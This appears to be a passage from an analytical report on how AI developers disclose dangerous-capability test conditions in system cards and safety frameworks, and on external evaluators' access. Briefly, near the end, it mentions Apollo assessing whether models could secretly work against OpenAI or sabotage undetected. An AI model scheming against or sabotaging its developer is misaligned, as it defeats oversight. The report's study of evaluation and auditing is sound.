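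The model version matters for this test. The o3-mini model scored 18% without safety training and 23% with it, another case in which removing refusals did not raise the score. The gap is about five of the 108 questions and could be due to chance. Among the o3 and o4-mini models, the only one to match or beat the median expert was a helpful-only version of o3 with web browsing. Readers can't make either comparison from the GPT-5.5 text.

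### The missing median

Omitting one human comparison score has a larger effect on what readers would conclude. OpenAI used to report two scores for the experts, a median of 42% and a "consensus" score of 54%. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) still gave both in August 2025, but by April 2026 OpenAI reported only the 54%.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) correctly reported that the company's best new model had scored 43.5%, below the threshold of 54%. But the model had also reached the level of the median expert. With 108 questions, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the result suggests that the model was about equal to a typical expert but does not show that it was better. In January 2025, o3-mini had scored little more than half the median expert's score.

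OpenAI had good reason to choose a threshold above the median if it wanted to know when a model matches a strong expert. But it could have kept both figures by adding a few words.

The label on the remaining figure also changed. The GPT-5.5 card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA. The GPT-5.6 and Astra cards give it as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, meaning one who did better than about 80% of the group. These measures can differ: on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the o3 card reports a consensus score of 80% and an 80th percentile score of 63%. OpenAI explains that it obtained the consensus on that test by taking the experts' most common answer to each question. Both measures could be 54% on ProtocolQA, but OpenAI doesn't explain the new label.

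The choice between the two measures can affect a result. OpenAI still uses the consensus score of 80% as its threshold for the test of hands-on knowledge, but uses the 80th percentile for its other three tests of how much a model can help novices. Astra scored 63.33% on the hands-on test, well below the consensus score but just above the 80th percentile. After an adjustment for refusals, it scored 90%, which is above both.

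### What OpenAI added

The refusal adjustment is the clearest improvement. OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper limit on how well the model could have done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this raised Astra's ProtocolQA score from 41.36% to 45.37%. The adjustment added almost 27 points on the test of hands-on knowledge. OpenAI had used it on that test since at least GPT-5.5, and extended it to ProtocolQA when Astra refused more often than earlier models.

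OpenAI also began to show how scores change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. Reasoning effort is part of the budget, a condition that the STREAM checklist requires only for full credit. Readers can use these curves to see whether scores were still rising at the highest setting. A single score at an unknown setting is little help in judging what the model could do with more effort.

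OpenAI still doesn't report the number of runs, but readers can infer a minimum from Astra's score of 41.36%. A single run of 108 questions can produce 40.74% (44 correct answers) or 41.67% (45), but nothing in between. If OpenAI marked each answer right or wrong and averaged several complete runs, it needed at least three to get 41.36%. With three runs, that score is 134 correct answers out of 324, and the adjusted score corresponds to 147, so the model refused 13 times.

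### The same pattern in other tests

OpenAI's account of its capture-the-flag hacking challenges lost details in a similar way. In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported that the model had 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. In the o3 card, it added that it had run each challenge 16 times to calculate the score for 12 attempts, but left out the limit on tool use. The GPT-5.5 card gives the same attempt rule and still omits the tool-use limit. It also drops the approximate number of challenges, previously given as "over 100".

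By contrast, OpenAI describes some of its newer tests in much more detail. In the GPT-5.5 card, it said it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, because of technical problems with the rest. It also gave the number of runs and the prompt setting, and said that the model could not see the source code. For one of the hacking tests in the Astra card, it listed everything the model received and explained how it combined five attempts into a score. OpenAI seems to describe a test most fully when it is new, then reuse and trim the description in later cards.

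Some changes are visible only to someone who reads two cards side by side:

- **Questions:** The virology test had 350 questions in the GPT-5.6 card and 322 in the Astra card. OpenAI may have moved to another edition of the test, but its description does not mention the change.
- **Thresholds:** For the protein-binding test, OpenAI proposed a threshold of 50% in the GPT-5.5 card and used 30% in the next one. For the DNA test, the threshold was 80% in the GPT-5.5 card, but the Astra card gives 90% as the one used in the past.
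- **Hardware:** In a test of predicting how well altered viruses assemble, GPT-5.6 had a computer with a graphics processor. Astra had one without, according to its card.

The thresholds did not affect any conclusion, because the models scored far below them. OpenAI based the later thresholds on a survey of 20 experts, which is a better basis than the reasoning it gave in April. But someone who read only the Astra card would not know that the DNA threshold had become harder to reach.

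The reported difference in hardware may matter more. On that test, OpenAI compared Astra's score of 0.528 with a score of 0.529 for GPT-5.6, the same figure it had published in July. If OpenAI did not rerun the older model and both hardware descriptions are right, the two models were tested on different computers, and Astra might have scored higher on the faster one. One of the descriptions could also be a mistake. Outsiders can notice the discrepancy only because OpenAI disclosed the hardware both times.

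### The Free Systems comparison

Campsie and colleagues made a wider comparison in their newsletter, Free Systems, where they tried to fit the main findings of each system card onto a trading card. In September 2026, they collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards and other release documents, which would take almost 32 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's cards were the longest on average, and the Astra card was OpenAI's longest.

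The reported average of about 30,700 words does not fit the total, since 476,000 words divided by 22 is about 21,600. The average may cover only what companies call system cards, and not the shorter model cards. In that case it could include at most 15 documents. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, the website that displays the set, lists the Astra card at about 28,000 words, so even OpenAI's longest card was slightly below the average.

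Campsie and colleagues found that longer cards did not make models easier to compare. Some companies focus on what the model can do, while others give more space to safety tests or to the decision to release it. When a company replaces a benchmark that has become too easy, readers also lose the comparison with its earlier models. OpenAI, for example, retired capture-the-flag challenges in the Astra card because recent models solved nearly all of them.

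They also call Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation. xAI had published cards for earlier models, including a late one for Grok 4, so this is a judgement about how much the company disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's record for Grok 4.1 fits that judgement, since it contained only one kind of elicitation detail.

The collection is better for comparing current models than for measuring change since 2024. The website covers 28 models from nine developers, but the oldest is o3, from April 2025. All seven Anthropic models came out between April and September 2026, and three developers have only one model each. OpenAI is the only company with a long series, and its nine models all came out after the Seoul commitments.

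### Do longer change notices leave less unannounced?

The best direct test of whether length improves disclosure used safety frameworks rather than system cards. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the published versions of twelve developers' frameworks and checked whether the companies told readers what they had changed. Zhu left out system cards because each describes one model at one time, whereas a framework contains standing promises that a company revises.

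Zhu broke each framework into individual commitments and compared consecutive versions, which gave 710 entries across twelve revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the company had to do, for example by raising a threshold or turning "must" into "may", and then looked for each change in the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. xAI published no such account for any of its four revisions, so the main results cover the 392 material changes in the other eight.

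Under the strict standard, a change counted as announced only if the company told readers in its account what had changed and in which direction. The companies failed to do this for 252 changes (64%). Under the lenient standard, the company only had to mention the general type of commitment, and companies still failed to do so for 118 changes (30%). Google DeepMind, for instance, reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but it had removed an example figure, a doubling of the speed of AI research, from one of its thresholds.

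Longer accounts tended to leave a slightly smaller share of changes unannounced. The rank correlation between an account's length in words and its share of unannounced changes was −0.24, where −1 would mean that the share always fell as length increased and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. The correlation was stronger, at −0.58, for the number of separate changes that a company listed. But with eight revisions, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so neither result is reliable.

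Showing readers the old and new text together is more informative than adding prose. For one new version of its framework, Anthropic published a marked-up copy and two written summaries. The marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the summaries left out or only vaguely described two of them.

Companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Zhu does not conclude that the difference was deliberate, since the people who write the announcements may care most about the new measures they worked on.

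The exact figures are uncertain because of how the changes were coded. Language models did the first pass and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. The models' codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. But when two other models coded a sample of the changes, they got strict rates of 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58% for the same sample. The finding that companies leave many changes unannounced therefore seems sound.

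System cards may well have the same problem, since OpenAI changed the ProtocolQA comparison scores and the virology question set without obvious notice. Nobody seems to have measured how common this is across cards. OpenAI's dated change log for the Astra card is useful, but it records edits to that card, not differences from the previous model's card.

### Is a long card worth having?

One argument for long cards is that nobody knows in advance which details will matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skips much of that card but accepts that many predictable results need to be there "in case something goes wrong". A result that looks dull at publication may be important evidence after an accident. Researchers can also search a long card and use software to compare it with earlier ones. A developer under pressure to write shorter cards might well cut the test conditions first,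 because few customers read them.

The argument against longer reports is that most people will not read hundreds of pages, so a developer can disclose an awkward fact without many readers noticing it. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reported that three models scored below the experts' consensus on the test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. The more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%, just above the consensus. OpenAI disclosed that result in the text beneath the chart, marked "not pictured", so anyone who looked only at the chart would have missed the one model that scored above the consensus.

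A long report can also seem more thorough than it is. In its cards for o3, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI used almost the same sentence to warn that other scaffolds, prompts or longer runs might bring out more ability. The warning is sensible, but it omits which scaffolds the company tried and how much difference they made. A ten-word description of the scaffold beside each result would be more useful than repeating the warning in every card.

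In practice, both views mostly support organising cards better. A long card does little harm if readers can quickly find the conditions of each test and see which tests affected the decision. OpenAI took a step towards this with GPT-6.2 by separating the tests it used to judge dangerous capabilities from "additional informational assessments", so someone checking the company's decision can start with the first group. A short table of each test's conditions, in the same format in every card, would make changes like the missing median much easier to spot.

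### Did the commitments make a difference?

The strongest evidence that the Seoul commitments changed anything comes from safety frameworks, which were due by the Paris summit. Twelve developers have published one. The first xAI draft in Zhu's collection is dated 10 February 2025, the day the summit opened. xAI had no earlier framework, so the deadline very probably affected when it published the draft. The evidence is weaker for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both published frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul summit.

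The commitments set no comparable deadline or list of contents for system cards, and the practice of publishing such cards began earlier. OpenAI published its GPT-4 card in March 2023, four months before the first White House commitments.

Companies that signed the commitments also differed in how much they reported, so a reader can infer very little about a company's cards from knowing that it signed. Anthropic, which signed at Seoul, publishes hundreds of pages. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) signed too, but the Future of Life Institute recorded no elicitation details from either in summer 2026. It also recorded none from DeepSeek or Alibaba, which had not signed. The commitments may still have had some effect, because some signatories might have disclosed even less without them.

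Several other causes could explain why cards grew:

- **More capable models:** OpenAI noted in the o3 card that the models were below its "High" threshold, so its framework did not require a report on safeguards. It treated GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and hacking, and that card has about five pages on safeguards.
- **New laws and rules:** The EU code began to apply in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026, both between the o3 and GPT-5.5 cards.
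- **Outside criticism:** OpenAI described the harder format of the virology test in the GPT-5.6 card as SecureBio's preferred setting. The STREAM auditors had criticised its use of the easier format nine months earlier.
- **Rivals:** Anthropic had named the harder format in its own card in May 2025, so OpenAI could also have been following a competitor.

These causes overlap. A framework that a company adopted because of a commitment may require a longer card when its models become more capable. In that case, both the commitment and the capability contributed. SecureBio also tests models for OpenAI, so it may have persuaded OpenAI privately rather than through published criticism.

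### What would isolate the effect?

A researcher could estimate the effect of the commitments by comparing how much reporting changed at companies that signed with how much it changed at similar companies that did not. Suppose average completeness rose from 30% before the commitments to 50% after them at the signatories, and from 20% to 35% at the other companies. Subtracting the others' 15-point improvement from the signatories' 20-point improvement gives an estimated effect of 5 points.

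This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had signed. That is hard to believe here because companies chose whether to sign, and those that already planned to publish more had less reason to refuse. Nearly all the developers with detailed cards signed, which leaves few companies for comparison. DeepSeek and Alibaba are the obvious candidates, but they work under different laws and release many of their models for anyone to download.

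Companies also influence each other. If a company that had not signed the commitments copied a signatory's longer card, the commitments would have affected both companies, and the method would underestimate the commitments' effect.

The measurements this method needs are also missing. The STREAM audit covered three cards from spring 2025, about a year after the Seoul commitments, and none from before the commitments. Neither company scorecard scores test conditions in a way that can be compared from year to year. To use the method, someone would have to apply the same checklist to every company's cards from 2023 onwards. Some items would not apply to the early cards because companies ran fewer tests for dangerous capabilities then.

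A before-and-after comparison would be easier but would give much weaker evidence. Zhu made one for California's law, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Companies left 60% of changes unannounced in three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in five revisions afterwards. Even if every change were independent, a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in six. The two groups also contain different companies and kinds of revision. The law may therefore have helped, had no effect or made things worse.

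Companies joined the White House commitments in July 2023, September 2023 and July 2024, so a researcher could also check whether each group's reporting improved soon after it joined. This would reduce the risk of mistaking a trend across all companies for an effect of the commitments. But several of the later companies released few frontier models, so there would be few cards to compare. A company may also decide to join and to publish more at the same time, for the same reason.

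The most practical option may be to compare different kinds of information within the same cards. The Seoul text names capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, but not scaffolds, attempts or discarded runs. If the commitments worked, companies should have improved most on what the text names. Laws, criticism and more capable models would affect both kinds of information, so part of their influence would cancel out. The comparison would be imperfect because a general description of a model's limitations is easier to write than a full account of a test, and companies might have added it first even without the commitments.

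The ProtocolQA example is consistent with a limited effect of this kind. OpenAI's cards now cover more risks, but the company has dropped or never reported several test conditions that none of its voluntary commitments mentions. One test cannot establish that pattern, but two people with a checklist could look for it by scoring the old cards, which still exist.

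## When may test conditions be withheld, and who can check them instead?

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a dangerous-capability test private, especially the questions and any prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Those reasons rarely apply to the conditions that system cards often omit, such as the number of attempts or which runs were excluded. When a detail is too sensitive to publish, a qualified outsider can check it privately and publish a confirmation. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators much deeper access, but none of the evaluators' reports so far seems to supply a test condition missing from a card.

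### The case for secrecy

The most serious reason to withhold test conditions is the risk of misuse. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may need questions and answers that would help someone build one. A full account of a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, would let readers repeat it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government AI bodies called the AAIMES Network, recommends publishing as much as possible by default but withholding anything that could help an attacker.

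Publishing the questions can also contaminate the test for later models. The AAIMES Network suggests withholding a large share of the questions rather than just a few, because a developer can use the published ones to generate similar training material. If a model does much better on the public questions than on similar private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. Outside evaluators have the same interest in keeping their tests private, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

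Developers also have trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes details of computing and training as commercially sensitive. A good scaffold can be valuable too, because the prompts and software that raise a test score may also improve the product. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

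Finally, developers often have little time to write before a release, and the state laws add to the pressure by requiring a report no later than the release. But a tester has to set the attempt limit, tools and budget before running a test, so copying them into a table should take minutes. A developer that runs out of time can also add details later, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both done with other parts of their cards.

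### Which conditions do these reasons cover?

Most test conditions have a part that a developer can safely publish and a part that it may have reason to withhold.

| Condition | Usually safe to publish | May need protection |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which snapshot, and whether it was helpful-only | How the developer removed the refusals |
| Safeguards | Which ones were on | Ways round them |
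| Scaffold | Its type and main parts | Code and full prompts |
| Tools | A list, such as web search or a debugger | Specialised tools for dangerous work |
| Attempts | The number, and how they became a score | Success rates for particular jailbreaks |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time or steps | Details of the computing system |
| Exclusions | How many tasks and runs, and why | The content of dangerous tasks |
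| Scoring | The rule, and who or what graded the answers | Answer keys for dangerous questions |
| Rule-out threshold | The figure and the reason for it | Almost nothing |

The number of attempts a model was given is the hardest test condition to justify withholding. Knowing that a model had 12 tries at a hacking challenge does not help anyone hack, and OpenAI has published that number for years. Tests of safeguards may be an exception, because attackers can use a known jailbreak's success rate to estimate how many tries they are likely to need. But customers need the same rate to judge the risk, and the dangerous information is the jailbreak itself.

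A developer can also say how many tasks it left out and why, as OpenAI did for CVE-Bench, without revealing what the tasks contain. Task names would usually reveal far less than a dangerous prompt, and a number would do where a name is sensitive.

A developer could also publish its scores, the number of questions and the confidence intervals without revealing any of the questions. The AAIMES Network wants almost all evaluations to come with confidence intervals, and gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

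Scaffolds are the difficult case, because a description detailed enough for others to copy may give away real engineering work. A proposal in *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* would reduce this problem by having an outside auditor run the test twice, once with the company's own scaffold and once with a standard one, and report both scores. If the model scored 60% with the first and 45% with the second, readers would learn that the company's scaffold added 15 points over the standard one, without learning how it worked. They could also compare the 45% with other models' scores in the standard scaffold.

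### How tiered disclosure would work

Under tiered disclosure, the public gets a summary, and a qualified outsider sees the rest and confirms that the summary is fair. The STREAM checklist already gives credit for withheld details if an independent party vouches for them.

A fuller version comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require authors to list every safety claim in a paper, the evidence needed to check it and one of three levels of disclosure:

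- **Public:** The authors release enough for others to repeat the test, and the claim gets full weight.
- **Controlled:** A confidential panel or approved auditor sees the sensitive material. The public gets a summary, the reasons for each redaction and a statement of what the reviewers examined. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** No outsider can see the material. The authors may mention the test as context, but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

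The third level is the most important part of the proposal because it discourages secrecy. Developers can currently withhold the details of a test and still rely on the result. The rule should rarely penalise developers for handling their most dangerous tests carefully, because government institutes in the UK and US already test models for biological risks, and there should rarely be a test that no outsider can safely examine.

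Authors could not simply choose the most convenient level, because reviewers would check the choice and the confidential panel could decide that material was not sensitive enough to withhold. By contrast, the Seoul commitments leave that judgement to the company. However, a conference can only set rules for papers. System cards do not go through peer review, so a regulator or the companies themselves would have to adopt something similar.

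Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as a test case because they consider its disclosure the most cooperative currently available. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside groups published their own evaluations. But Anthropic redacted important parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce the main safety claims.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) focuses on who would do the private checking. It proposes regular inspections inside the company, with a redacted report for the public and the full version for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. To protect secrets, a company could show its most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on its own premises. Companies already share secrets with financial auditors and firms they hire to test their security.

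They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they regard as the best of current practice, the auditor still relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do that. This reliance on the company matters when runs are excluded, because an auditor who receives a list of runs from the developer can check those runs but needs the original logs to find out whether any are missing.

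Many contributors to this proposal work for organisations that would carry out such inspections, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They therefore have an interest in the outcome, but they also know from experience what evaluators currently lack.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

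OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026) sets out many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each organisation gets the resources OpenAI considers necessary for its assessment, which can include model snapshots, source code, test data and conversations with researchers. All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

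| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Its risk assessments, after any redactions |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and records of flagged behaviour | Two reports, with methods, conclusions and limitations |
| METR, at OpenAI | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, under the general terms |
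| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Lessons and findings, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | What its agreed assessment requires | Findings, under the general terms |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

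Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than independent assessment. Goodfire might still find important problems, but if its main audience is inside OpenAI, the public may learn little about them.

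### What the evaluators have published so far

METR used inside access to Anthropic for its first large report under these arrangements, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

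Anthropic said that it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern for a report about how a company speeds up its research, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts on a biology test.

METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table in a system card would show readers which missing details the developer had withheld on purpose.

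A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares public and private evidence more directly. It covers a report that Anthropic publishes separately from its system cards, and METR had access to the private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

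*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold.

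An inside evaluator could find this kind of problem in a system card, for instance by comparing a published score with the full set of runs. No published report seems to include such a check yet. The agreements with OpenAI may not change this soon, because the first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use. Apollo will come closest, since one of its tasks is to judge whether strong testing fails to bring out sabotage. The White House Accord's auditors have no deadline.

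Redaction has not always been so extensive. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, says that METR saw five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because evaluators then rely on material that the company never meant to publish.

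### Can outsiders be trusted to check?

Access does not guarantee useful results, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) indicates. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said, according to EconoTimes. An evaluator based at the company could still run a weak test, or run a good one but have to withhold the details.

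Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a broader argument. Safety standards cannot develop, in her view, if everyone has to rely on private judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives three reasons for publishing the evidence itself:

- Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult.
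- Scientists outside the industry could take part in setting standards, and they have less to gain from fast development.
- Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly one.

Cotra's first reason conflicts with the one Anthropic gave for its redactions. She wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, while Anthropic does not want to speed up its rivals. Sometimes the same information would do both. For example, a description of how a company monitors its training might help a competitor train more safely and more quickly. Most test conditions do not raise this problem, because a rival learns very little from a threshold or a list of exclusions.

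Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, and acknowledges that METR withheld its own prompts and code for an earlier investigation. Six weeks after her essay, METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of the November report.

Outside evaluators may also lack independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, but it accepted free use of the company's models. Money is therefore less of a concern than Anthropic's control over future access, which gives an evaluator a reason to avoid conflict even if nobody applies pressure.

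Developers worry that every outsider with access is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that METR limits knowledge of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to them by codenames. The incidents are a reason to limit carefully who sees dangerous prompts or model weights, but not to keep harmless test settings out of a public card.

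Outside evaluators also leave out important details about their own work. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, 13 by developers and seven by outside groups. The table shows how many gave at least minimal information.

| Information | Developers' reports (of 13) | Outside groups' reports (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model, computing or time | 4 | 3 |
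| How the evaluators were chosen, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 | 0 |
| What would make the result out of date | 0 | 0 |

None of the reports earned the top score on either of the first two items. Even the three that covered selection or contracts mostly described the people who took the tests for comparison, not the evaluators. The sample is small and Staufer and colleagues chose it themselves, so the difference between developers and outsiders means little. They also scored only what the reports disclosed, not how good the tests were.

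These omissions matter because access affects what an evaluator can find. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. If an outside group had two days with a model that still had its safeguards on, the group's failure to find a dangerous capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, and readers need to know about both limits. Yet only two of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined called for reports to disclose the evaluators' access and resources, and none of the six company policies did.

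METR's November report is better on this point than the reports in that sample. It discloses that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks on the work and held about 15 interviews. It also discloses the financial terms and Anthropic's right to redact.
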